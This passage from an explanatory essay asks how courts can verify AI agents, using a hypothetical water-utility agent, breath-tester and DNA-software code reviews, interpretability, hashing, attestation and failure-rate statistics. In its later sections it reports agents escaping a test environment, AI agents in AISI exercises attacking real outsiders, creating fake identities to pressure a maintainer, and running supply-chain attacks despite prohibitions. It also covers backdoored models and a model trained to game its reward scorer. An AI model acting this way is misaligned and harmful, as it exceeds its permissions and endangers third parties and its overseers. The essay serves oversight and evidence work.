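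In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and search advertising. He announced his remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment on 5 December, according to Badini's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The six-year judgment requires Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, and a committee of five experts in fields such as software engineering, AI and data security helps oversee the sharing. In the opinion reproduced in Picker (2025), Mehta made the provisions on the committee effective immediately, 60 days before the rest.

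Google (2025) objected that the governments' draft gave the committee "substantive powers" to define what the company had to do. The objection raises the same problem as Lessig's appointment, because a committee that decides which privacy safeguards are adequate is partly deciding what the order means. Courthouse News reports that Mehta regarded the committee as an "instrument" for helping the Justice Department, and that he did not want to settle minor conflicts but would still hear significant objections from Google.

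This committee has no record comparable to Microsoft's yet. In April 2026, *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was still proposing how it should work. The specialists who contributed included employees of the search engine DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace. People in the industry know what to look for, but their employers could gain from the result. A committee for the water agent would face the same difficulty, since many people who understand advanced models work for a developer, used to, or hope to.

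### Which technical evidence a court will admit

Federal judges apply a test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) to decide whether a jury may hear an expert. The judge considers whether the expert's method can be and has been tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party offering the expert to show that the method is more likely than not reliable.

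An expert who said that the agent was safe because "similar models have performed well" would probably fail the *Daubert* test, while one who had run 300 trials on the town's make of controller and reported every failure would have a much better chance. But the evidence rules do not apply to warrant applications, and judges relax them when deciding interim injunctions. *Daubert* is therefore weakest in some of the hearings where a judge must rule before a deployment begins.

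Baker and Hobart suggest that judges also ask whether the model is doing the job it was designed for when considering any AI evidence. A developer might have tested the water agent's model thoroughly on office computers, but those tests would reveal little about how it performs with pumps.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge tested Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, himself. An expert had used it to check his estimate of a trust's losses, but could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. The judge entered the same question on three court computers and got three answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. The differences were small, but they showed that Copilot could not reliably repeat a calculation.

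The rules also have a gap when nobody offers an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No federal evidence rule squarely forbids this testimony.

Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying the reliability requirements for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert witness. Suppose the water agent produces a log entry, "patch installed at 14:03", and a report concluding that an old valve caused a pump to fail. The report resembles an expert's opinion, so the rule would cover it. The log entry looks more like an ordinary record, and a court would mainly ask whether it was authentic and complete.

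The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence. A trial lawyers' association complained that this could include location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) sets out a narrower version from May 2026. It covers only AI, requires advance notice, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The draft's explanatory note also tells judges to ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system works, the judge should usually exclude its output unless an expert can show how the developer trained it and that it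 is rarely wrong.

Rule 707 is not law, and its prospects have worsened. The committee decided in May to study it further instead of publishing the new draft, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes a meeting on 15 October at which specialists struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI evidence project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

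Other jurisdictions have moved faster. Utah's legislature has created its own Rule 707, which largely repeats the state's existing rule on experts (Utah Courts, 2026). An Ontario committee has proposed that parties who use AI-generated evidence disclose the system, its training methods and the prompts (Legal 500, *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon*, 2026), and the prompts would have been useful in *Weber*.

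### Trade secrets

A trade secret does not usually stop an American court from ordering disclosure. The judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the material and what they may do with it. Some orders let the other side's lawyers and independent experts read the material but not its executives. For source code, the order often requires the expert to work in an inspection room, on a computer without an internet connection.

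Strict conditions can make access almost useless. In *Pickett*, TrueAllele's developer offered to let the defence expert read the code but take only handwritten notes, and wanted the expert to accept $1 million in liability for a leak. An expert who can't run the program or search its code properly may miss a fault they would otherwise find quickly.

A developer that hosts the inspection can also damage the experts' work by accident. In the New York copyright case, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on computers it controlled. In November 2024, its engineers erased search results that the experts had saved on one of those computers. The publishers said that they had spent more than 150 hours on the searches and had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change that the publishers had requested. A judge could avoid this by having a neutral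 company run the computers, although the developer might reasonably worry about letting its weights leave its premises.

The EU's Court of Justice considered trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, would not adequately explain it and said its method was a trade secret.

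The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company believed an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much she could see. Austria could not have a rule that trade secrets always override the right to an explanation.

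Stewart would go further and let the person affected run the changed data through the system themselves. This is a good check on an explanation, because a company could otherwise choose changes that make its system look sensible. The right in *Dun & Bradstreet* covers automated decisions about an individual, so a household could not use it when the water agent patches a pump. A court could still use the same procedure, reading the developer's secrets before deciding what the household's expert may see.

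### Classified information and United States v. Michaud

When a government cites national security, the other side may never see the evidence. In some UK civil cases, a judge can hold a closed hearing, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the excluded party's interests. After seeing the secret material, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that party. This makes technical claims hard to contest, because the person who knows what happened can't tell the advocate which part of the government's account is wrong.

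In American criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets the government offer a summary in place of a secret document. The judge can accept it only if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make a defence. If the government still refuses to disclose something the defence needs, the judge can exclude a witness, decide the disputed point against the government or dismiss the charges.

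*United States v. Michaud* shows how this choice works with secret code. In 2015, the FBI took over Playpen, a hidden website for child abuse images, and ran it for about two weeks. The agency sent visitors' computers a program that reported their real internet addresses, and used the results to charge Jay Michaud in Washington State. The FBI gave his expert the part of the program that collected the address but withheld the exploit, which had got past his browser's security.

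The FBI compared the exploit to a way of unlocking a front door, which would not show what somebody did inside the house. The defence replied that the exploit might have changed the computer or left it open to other intruders. Only someone with the code could check this. In 2016, Judge Robert Bryan accepted that the defence needed the exploit and that the government had a valid reason to keep it secret. He did not force the FBI to hand it over, but he barred the evidence that the program had produced. In March 2017, the Justice Department dropped the charges rather than reveal the code. Judges in other Playpen cases refused to order disclosure because they did not think the exploit would help the defence.

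A civil claimant can be much worse off. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report without a judge reading it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures, and the families said it contained no military secrets. In such cases the court excludes the withheld evidence, and the claimant has to prove the claim without it.

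### When a party refuses access

If a party in an American civil case disobeys an order for access, the judge can treat the disputed fact as proved, bar that party from using related evidence, or decide the case against it. The judge can use these powers to punish a refusal, but also has to decide what the refusal implies about the system.

A developer with a safe agent may still refuse access to protect its secrets, so a judge should remove the good reasons for secrecy before treating a refusal as a sign of danger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the judge thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the water agent is unsafe. If 60 per cent of developers with safe agents would refuse access, and 90 per cent of those with unsafe ones, a refusal should raise the judge's estimate only to about 27 per cent. Now suppose the judge offers a secure inspection room and an independent expert,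 and the refusal rate falls to 10 per cent among developers with safe agents but stays at 90 per cent among those with unsafe ones. A refusal should then raise the estimate from 20 per cent to about 69 per cent.

The judge should also limit the consequence of withholding material to what that material could have proved. For example, a developer that hands over the log for 3 March but withholds the weights has not hidden what the agent did that day. Without this limit, a claimant could demand everything, wait for a refusal and win without evidence.

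Even when secrecy is justified, someone has to bear the loss it causes, and that should normally be the party that relies on the secret system. In Michaud's case that was the FBI, which could not use the evidence its program had gathered. An agency that wants approval for the water agent but will not let anyone examine it should not get approval for the uses that nobody could check. A resident who seeks an injunction starts with the burden of proof, but once they have used the evidence available to them to show a real danger, the agency should have to respond with the material it controls.

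Cen and Alur's comparison of audits with statistical tests shows why the starting assumption matters. Suppose the developer allows an examiner only 20 trials of an agent that damages one controller in 20. The examiner has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no damage. If the court presumes that the agent is safe until someone proves otherwise, the developer benefits from keeping the number of trials small. If the developer instead has to prove that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, it needs about 300 clean trials for the usual 95 per cent confidence, so it has a reason to offer more access.

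The agency may be unable to provide access because the developer owns the model. The Houston school district was in this position when it used secret scores to dismiss teachers. A court can order an outside company to produce evidence, but if the company is abroad or successfully claims a privilege, the agency should still bear the consequences of the missing evidence. It could have refused to sign a contract that gave it no right to have the agent inspected.

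## What can be verified about how a system is built

An expert with full access to a system can establish some facts about it almost beyond dispute but can hardly establish others. Courts have been most successful at verifying conventional software, in which a programmer has written every rule.

### A breath tester's source code

In New Jersey, 20 people charged with drink-driving challenged Draeger's Alcotest 7110, a breath tester. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court had to decide whether prosecutors could convict drivers on its results alone. Draeger at first refused to release the source code, so the retired judge whom the court had appointed to hear the evidence relied on tests with samples of known alcohol content. He found the machine generally reliable. After Draeger joined the case in 2007, the court sent the case back to the judge for a review of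 the code. According to a defence lawyer's account in Slashdot's *Court Orders Breathalyzer Code Opened, Reveals Mess*, Base One Technologies reviewed the code for the defendants and SysTest Labs reviewed it for Draeger.

The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, which reacts chemically to alcohol, so two breaths give four readings. If the readings are close enough, the machine reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place. If they are too far apart, it requires a third breath.

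Three breaths give six readings, but the programmer had reserved memory for only four, so the machine lost the second fuel-cell reading. If that reading was 0.079 per cent and the next lowest was 0.081, the machine would have reported 0.08, the legal limit, instead of 0.07. Tests with known samples could easily miss this fault because it appeared only after a third breath. Draeger's own expert found it in the code, and the programmer admitted the mistake.

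| What the review found | Effect | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Too little memory for six readings | Could report too high a result after a third breath | Ordered a correction, and a recalculation by hand in pending cases |
| Detection of catastrophic errors switched off | The machine would probably freeze | Ordered the state to have it switched back on |
| An adjustment for ageing fuel cells | Raised some fuel-cell readings | Accepted it, but required recalibration every six months instead of every year |
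| A formula that favours later readings | Gives more weight to air from deep in the lungs | Accepted it |
| An outdated, untidy programming style | No proven wrong result | Required no particular standard |

The adjustment for ageing fuel cells could close up to a quarter of the gap between the infrared and fuel-cell readings. If the infrared reading was 0.100 and the fuel-cell reading was 0.092, the adjustment could raise the fuel-cell reading to 0.094. Draeger had promoted the two measurements as independent, but the adjustment made the fuel-cell reading depend partly on the infrared one. The court accepted the adjustment because the machine still measured known samples correctly. Fuel-cell readings were also sometimes higher than infrared ones, which would be hard to explain if hidden code always pushed them up towards the infrared readings.

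The programmer revealed the adjustment, which neither independent reviewer had noticed. The court still said it was confident that the review had exposed the code's errors, which seems too generous when two teams with full access had missed a whole formula. If a reviewer reports finding no hidden function, a judge should ask which parts of the code they read and whether they questioned the people who wrote it.

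An update caused another serious problem. An earlier court had misdescribed how far apart the readings could be, in effect doubling the permitted range. The forensic scientist in charge of the programme knew that the description was mathematically wrong, but the state had Draeger reprogram the machine to use the wider range. In one of the Supreme Court's examples, the four readings are 0.080, 0.084, 0.089 and 0.091, with an average of 0.086. The correct range runs from 0.081 to 0.091, so the lowest reading makes the test invalid. The updated machine would have accepted anything from 0.076 to 0.096. Ordinarily, about 5 per cent of drivers would have needed a third breath, but after the update almost none gave one. The Supreme Court barred prosecutors from relying on two-breath results outside the correct range in pending cases.

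### What happened to the corrections

The New Jersey Supreme Court told the state to have the software corrected "forthwith". It also required that only Draeger be able to change the software, that every printed result show the software version, and that the state give specific notice of future changes. Five years later, the machines were still running the old version. According to the court's 2013 order in *State v. Chun*, a corrected version existed, but installing it would have made the state's database of results unusable. The court excused the state from making the corrections and let prosecutors keep using worksheets to check results by hand.

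This remedy was workable because the machine printed all its readings, so anyone with a calculator could find the right answer. But if a software fault leads the water agent to install a bad patch, nobody can recalculate the patch afterwards.

Approval of one model also did not carry over to the next. When the state replaced the 7110 with the Alcotest 9510, it had to return to court in January 2023, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's order in *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham*. The court paused some prosecutions but later dismissed the litigation and lifted the pause, according to New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters*.

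### An undisclosed function in DNA software

New York City's crime laboratory developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyse mixtures of DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture divided by its probability if it isn't. The program calculates a ratio at each of 15 places in the DNA and multiplies them. A result above 1 is evidence that the suspect's DNA is in the mixture, and a result below 1 is evidence that it isn't.

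The laboratory used the program in about 1,350 cases and refused for years to let defence experts read the code. In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni found the code relevant to a gun case, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, then found an undisclosed function. It ignored any location in the DNA where the genetic variants found together made up at least 97 per cent of those in any of four reference populations.

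Suppose 14 places give a combined ratio of 200, and the fifteenth gives 0.1 because it points away from the suspect. The full result is 20, which the laboratory describes as "moderate" support. If the program drops the fifteenth place, the result is 200, which the laboratory calls "strong", and the printed report doesn't show that a place was dropped.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the effect by running the program with the function on and off. They used the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's original validation of the program. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 24 per cent, and tended to make people whose DNA was absent look more like contributors. The team included Adams and two lawyers from defence organisations, so it had an interest in the result, but the code is now public and anyone can repeat the experiment.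 *Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool* tested a close copy of the model and found more mixed results. On average, dropping a place helped the suspect if six variants appeared there and hurt them if five did.

The function apparently dates from 2011, when the laboratory took its newly introduced program offline to fix a mathematical problem. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the laboratory ran a "performance check" on the new version, but did not repeat the full validation or notify the state commission, which had approved the original. An official later argued that the change had not affected the method. The laboratory replaced the program at the start of 2017 and still defends its science.

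Reading the code mattered more for the DNA analysis software than for the Alcotest, a breath tester. An examiner can check a breath tester's answer with a sample of known alcohol concentration. Even when the examiner knows who contributed to a DNA mixture, experts generally accept that it has no single correct likelihood ratio, so a wrong number can look plausible.

The New York review influenced the New Jersey Appellate Division's decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), which ordered access to the code of the DNA program TrueAllele. Several validation studies supported TrueAllele, but its developer had taken part in them, and no independent reviewer had checked whether the code implemented the mathematics correctly. The court reported no fault in TrueAllele, so the case is a precedent for examining code but doesn't show what an examination would find. Prosecutors asked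 the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information (Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021)). The developer of a rival program, STRmix (2021), also disputed some briefs' claims about errors in STRmix's code.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can read every other program and correctly report whether it is safe. The same is true of any yes-or-no question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for every program.

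No checker can always tell whether a program will ever open valve 7. If one could, someone could take a program that searches for the solution to a mathematical puzzle and add a final line, "open valve 7". The new program would open the valve only if the search ended, so the checker could be used to find out whether it ever ends. The same method would work for any program, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always tell whether a program will finish.

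The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program. For example, a small program might control chlorine dosing as follows:

1. Read the requested dose.
2. If it is above 2 milligrams per litre, change it to 2.
3. If it is below 0, change it to 0.
4. Send the dose to the pump.

If every request is an ordinary number, this program can never send a dose above 2, even for requests nobody has tested. But many programming languages also have a special value meaning "not a number", which is neither above 2 nor below 0 and would pass both checks. An expert who claims to have proved a program safe should therefore state the proof's assumptions, and the judge can ask who checked them.

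Proofs of larger programs are possible but take a lot of work. In 2009, researchers in Australia announced a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, did what its specification required. The proof took about 20 person-years. A program that only decides whether to pass on the water agent's commands could be much shorter.

### Why weights are harder to read than code

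The main obstacle to proving something about a neural network is its size. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved safety properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each, whereas a large language model has billions of weights. Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for proving how arbitrary programs behave, is not the main obstacle because each pass through the network is a fixed series of calculations that always ends.

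A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, such as "never send a dose above 2." "Never endanger the water supply" is too vague. A language model adds another difficulty because its input can be almost any text. If the model only suggests a dose and the small program described above limits it, an expert can prove that the limit holds without proving anything about the model.

A reader can usually work out what a line of code means. The comparison with 2 in the dosing program has one purpose, and an engineer can find every place where the program uses the result. A weight of 0.0173 can't be interpreted by itself, because the model may use it when processing chlorine levels, French grammar and football scores, and its effect depends on millions of other weights. The Alcotest's programmer could explain both his memory mistake and his fuel-cell formula in court, but no engineer chose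 the value 0.0173 or can explain its purpose.

Somebody may even have hidden a behaviour deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can give it a secret trigger that no practical amount of testing with inputs will reveal, if standard assumptions in cryptography are correct. For some simple kinds of model, even an examiner with all the weights could not find the trigger. An inspection that finds no trigger therefore can't rule one out, though the proof doesn't suggest that such triggers are common.

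### Interpretability research as evidence

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Their methods improved considerably in 2025, and some results are strong enough to help a court answer a narrow question.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. A judge should therefore not treat an agent's explanation of its own action as a record of what happened inside it.

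The researchers tested their account by changing internal signals and checking whether the output changed as predicted. An expert could test the water agent the same way. If suppressing one signal stops the agent from restarting a pump in 95 of 100 repeated runs, that is good evidence that the signal contributed to the restart. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of work. The expert should disclose how many attempts failed, since a party could otherwise present only the one that supported its case.

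In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only try inputs and failed. This supports giving a court's expert more than black-box access, but four teams and one planted aim do not establish an error rate. The result also doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough, because the successful teams used the training data too.

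A method that takes less computing power is to train a small program, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that appears when a user is planning a cyberattack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) that existing probes trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones. New designs and more varied training data improved the results. A water agent builds up a long history as it works, so a probe tested only on short maintenance requests might miss a problem in the tenth hour of a repair.

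Cen and Alur favour black-box tests partly because a recorded output comes straight from the system. An expert who looks inside the model must also show that the internal pattern means what they claim. For now, research on a model's internals can help explain an action the agent has taken or give a reason to investigate further. It can't support a statement that the model has no dangerous tendency, because a method that explains part of a computation may miss the part that produces one.

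### Checking which version is running

An expert can check without understanding a model whether somebody has changed it, by comparing cryptographic hashes of its file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file using a public formula. One widely used formula, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whether the file is one letter or a model of several hundred gigabytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash.

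Suppose the water agent's maximum chlorine dose is stored in a file that contains only the character 2, and the judge's order records the file's hash. The developer's next update changes the 2 to a 3.

| File | Contents | SHA-256 hash (first 16 of 64 characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the judge | 2 | d4735e3a265e16ee |
| After the update | 3 | 4e07408562bedb8b |

If a new model file's hash differs from the hash of the approved file, the approval does not cover the new file. Anyone with a copy of the new file can compare the hashes in seconds, without trusting the developer or knowing what the file does. Changing even one weight out of billions would produce a different hash.

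A hash doesn't show whether a change matters. If the developer replaced 2 with 2.0, the hash would change even though the limit stayed the same. An order should therefore list separate hashes for the weights, the instructions, the list of tools and the permissions. New weights could then require a new application, while a spelling correction in the instructions might only require notice. If New York's commission had recorded a hash when it approved the DNA program, it could have discovered the 2011 change by asking for a new hash. It would still have needed someone to read the code to learn that the change dropped data.

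The developer could also show the court an approved file while its servers run a different one. Attestation is designed to detect this. In a common design, a security chip hashes the software as the machine starts, then signs the hashes with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. An outside computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved list. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a large system of this kind introduced in 2024, an iPhone sends requests only to servers whose signed hashes match software that Apple has listed publicly.

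Attestation depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract such keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is much easier for a developer that owns the servers than for a distant hacker. If the developer might cheat, the court should require that someone else host the machines or that the developer allow surprise inspections.

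### Permissions, network routes and instructions

An engineer can read an agent's permissions as settings, but the combined effect of several hundred rules is easy to misjudge. Software can check the rules exhaustively. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies Using SMT* (Backes et al., 2018) describes Zelkova, an Amazon tool that translates access rules into logic and determines whether any possible request would get through, instead of trying a sample of requests. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the language for writing access rules is much more limited than a full programming language.

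The check has to include indirect routes. The water agent may have no permission to write to a pump controller but still be able to write to a maintenance server. If that server copies its files to the controllers every night, the agent can change a controller by changing those files. An expert should list every machine the agent can change, then every machine those machines can change, and continue until the list stops growing.

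Limits on network routes are easiest to verify when they are physical. A data diode lets information travel in only one direction, for instance because one end has a light source and the other has only a sensor. If the only connection between a pump and the agent's server is a diode that carries data from the pump to the server, the agent can read the pump's pressure but can't send the pump a command. An inspector can confirm this by tracing the cables and checking for wireless links or forgotten modems.

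The system prompt is the text that an operator places before a user's requests to tell the model how to behave. An expert can read it, and comparing hashes will reveal any change. An approval should list the system prompt separately because changing it can alter the model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts. Reading a published prompt shows what the operator told the model to do, but testing is needed to check whether the model follows those instructions.

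### Proving that an operator followed its procedure

A court may need to know whether an operator applied the rule it said it would use, even when there is good reason to keep the rule or the data secret. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed using cryptography to verify this without revealing the secret information.

Suppose the water agency uses a secret formula to decide which utilities' flaws the agent will patch first. Publishing the formula and the data would reveal the weakest networks to attackers. A town suspects that the agency moved it down the list after a political quarrel.

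Before it starts, the agency combines the formula with a long random number and publishes a hash of the result. This hash, called a commitment, would no longer match if the agency changed the formula later. The random number stops outsiders from identifying the formula by hashing likely guesses. The agency makes a similar commitment to the data. When it produces the list, it also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which the town can verify on its own. This mathematical proof shows that the list came from the committed formula and data without revealing either.

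If the proof is valid, the agency did not move the town down the list by hand after making the commitments. It could still have chosen an unfair formula or entered false data at the start. A judge could check for both by reading the formula in private and comparing the town's data with its real equipment.

These proofs were too slow for large AI models in 2017. By 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving one run for each of the water agent's 10,000 daily actions could keep about 104 machines running day and night. Many actions involve more than one run, so the actual number of machines would be higher. The agency might therefore prove only the ten actions that change a controller. A proof would establish only that the approved model produced the command, not that the command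 was wise.

A simpler check is to run the same model again on the same input and compare the results. They often differ even when developers remove deliberate randomness, because small rounding differences can change the output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one prompt. Rewriting some of the underlying calculations made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the model. A court could require the rewritten calculations for actions that affect pumps, so that an expert with the same weights, software and input could confirm which model had produced a disputed command.

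### When the controls fail

Controls around a model are easier to verify than the model itself. A dose limit, a permission or a one-way cable follows a short, exact rule, and an expert can inspect it without predicting what the model will do. A court order that relies on such controls also stays applicable through more model updates, because new weights don't change what the agent's account is allowed to do.

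Controls can fail. OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment meant to contain them and into Hugging Face. The NSA relied on a filter that had never worked at one collection site. Draeger had switched off the detection of catastrophic errors in its Alcotest breath-testing machine. People can also misuse a sound machine. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that Alcotest results were inadmissible when the machines had been calibrated without a required thermometer check. The problem affected more than 20,000 tests, although nobody had changed the code.

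Inspecting the controls could have revealed most of these failures, which supports checking controls more often instead of giving up on them. The escape from the test environment is more worrying, because an agent that is good at finding security flaws may defeat a control that passed its inspection. Adding more controls helps less than it seems. Two controls that each fail one time in 100 should both fail one time in 10,000 only if their failures are unrelated. If both depend on the same password server, an agent that takes over that server defeats both.

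Physical limits are stronger than limits set in software. If a dosing pump is too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine, no software command can make it do so. A judge can verify the pump's maximum output from its specifications and a measurement, and the limit will hold for any AI model the agency connects later.

But the agent can also do harm with permissions it needs for its work. To install patches, it must be able to change a controller's software, and an access rule can't distinguish a good patch from a bad one. The agency could set the controllers to accept only patches that the equipment's manufacturer has tested and digitally signed. The agent would then choose when and where to install a patch, but not what it contained. A separate program could block installation while the reservoir is low. Both limits can be checked, and both leave the agent fewer decisions that could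 hurt anyone. The agent might still restart the wrong pump at a bad moment, and a judge can't learn how often that would happen by inspecting the controls.

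## What tests can show about how a system behaves

To learn how often the water agent would restart the wrong pump, testers have to run it many times and count the mistakes. A judge can calculate the most important part of the count's margin of error by hand.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agency runs the agent 300 times on the replica network and no pump stops. The agent may still have a fault that appears once in a few hundred runs. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be about 5 per cent. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate only if it would give the observed result a chance of 5 per cent or less. The 300 clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above 1 per cent, but not lower ones.

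The same calculation works for any large number of runs. If an agent has no failures in n independent runs, the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is about

3 / n

The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero.

Whether a bound of 1 per cent is good enough depends on how much work the agent does. If each run tested one task and the agent carried out 10,000 tasks a day, up to 100 could fail every day. If it changed only ten pump controllers a day, the same bound would mean up to one failure every ten days. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, or more runs if any failed.

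| Failures during the test | Runs needed to support "below 1 in 100" | Runs needed to support "below 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |

If each run takes an hour and the agency has ten replica controllers, 30,000 runs take 125 days. In that time, a model updated weekly would change 17 times.

The agency should choose the number of runs before it starts testing. If it adds runs after each failure and stops once the overall result looks good enough, an unsafe agent gets several chances to pass.

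The runs must also be independent, which means that the result of one doesn't change the probability that the next will fail. Suppose the agency writes ten repair jobs and runs each 30 times. If the agent's success depends almost entirely on the job, the agency has ten useful observations instead of 300. Even if the agent succeeds at all ten jobs, it could still fail on about a quarter of all jobs.

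### "It did" and "it will not"

A single properly recorded run can prove that the agent stopped a pump. Because no number of clean runs can prove that it will never stop one, the agency can instead offer a statement that a test can support, such as "this version stopped no pump in 30,000 runs on these four makes of controller".

A single pump stoppage shows only that the failure can happen. To meet the *Winter* test for an injunction, a resident would also need some evidence of how often it happens.

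### Agents that attacked outsiders

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

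Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well, is about 4 to 15 per cent. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 16 per cent, but that would count a run with several actions more than once.

The 8.2 per cent rate is a poor description of any particular model. Nine of the ten runs came from the 43 in which AISI used Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21 per cent, with an interval of roughly 10 to 36 per cent. The other came from the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and there were none in the 44 runs with the remaining five models. The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

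None of these figures estimates how often an AI agent in ordinary use will attack strangers. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents which uses of the open internet were allowed. AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

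The water agent would resemble the tested agents more than an ordinary chatbot does. It has to connect to a network and look for security flaws, so the developer might supply a version with weaker filters. A utility could reasonably use AISI's result to demand a test of the agent with its real settings, but could not present 8.2 per cent as the rate to expect from that agent.

AISI then tested newer models in a simulation based on incidents like this one. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no agent could reach a real system. The filters were again off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

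OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives other figures from AISI's testing before the model's release. Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500, or 0.4 per cent, when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. A lawyer could quote 29.2, 12 or 0.4 per cent for the same model, and a judge would have to ask which runs and instructions each figure covers. The fall to 0.4 per cent is good evidence that a clear prohibition helps, but with only two attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 1.4 per cent.

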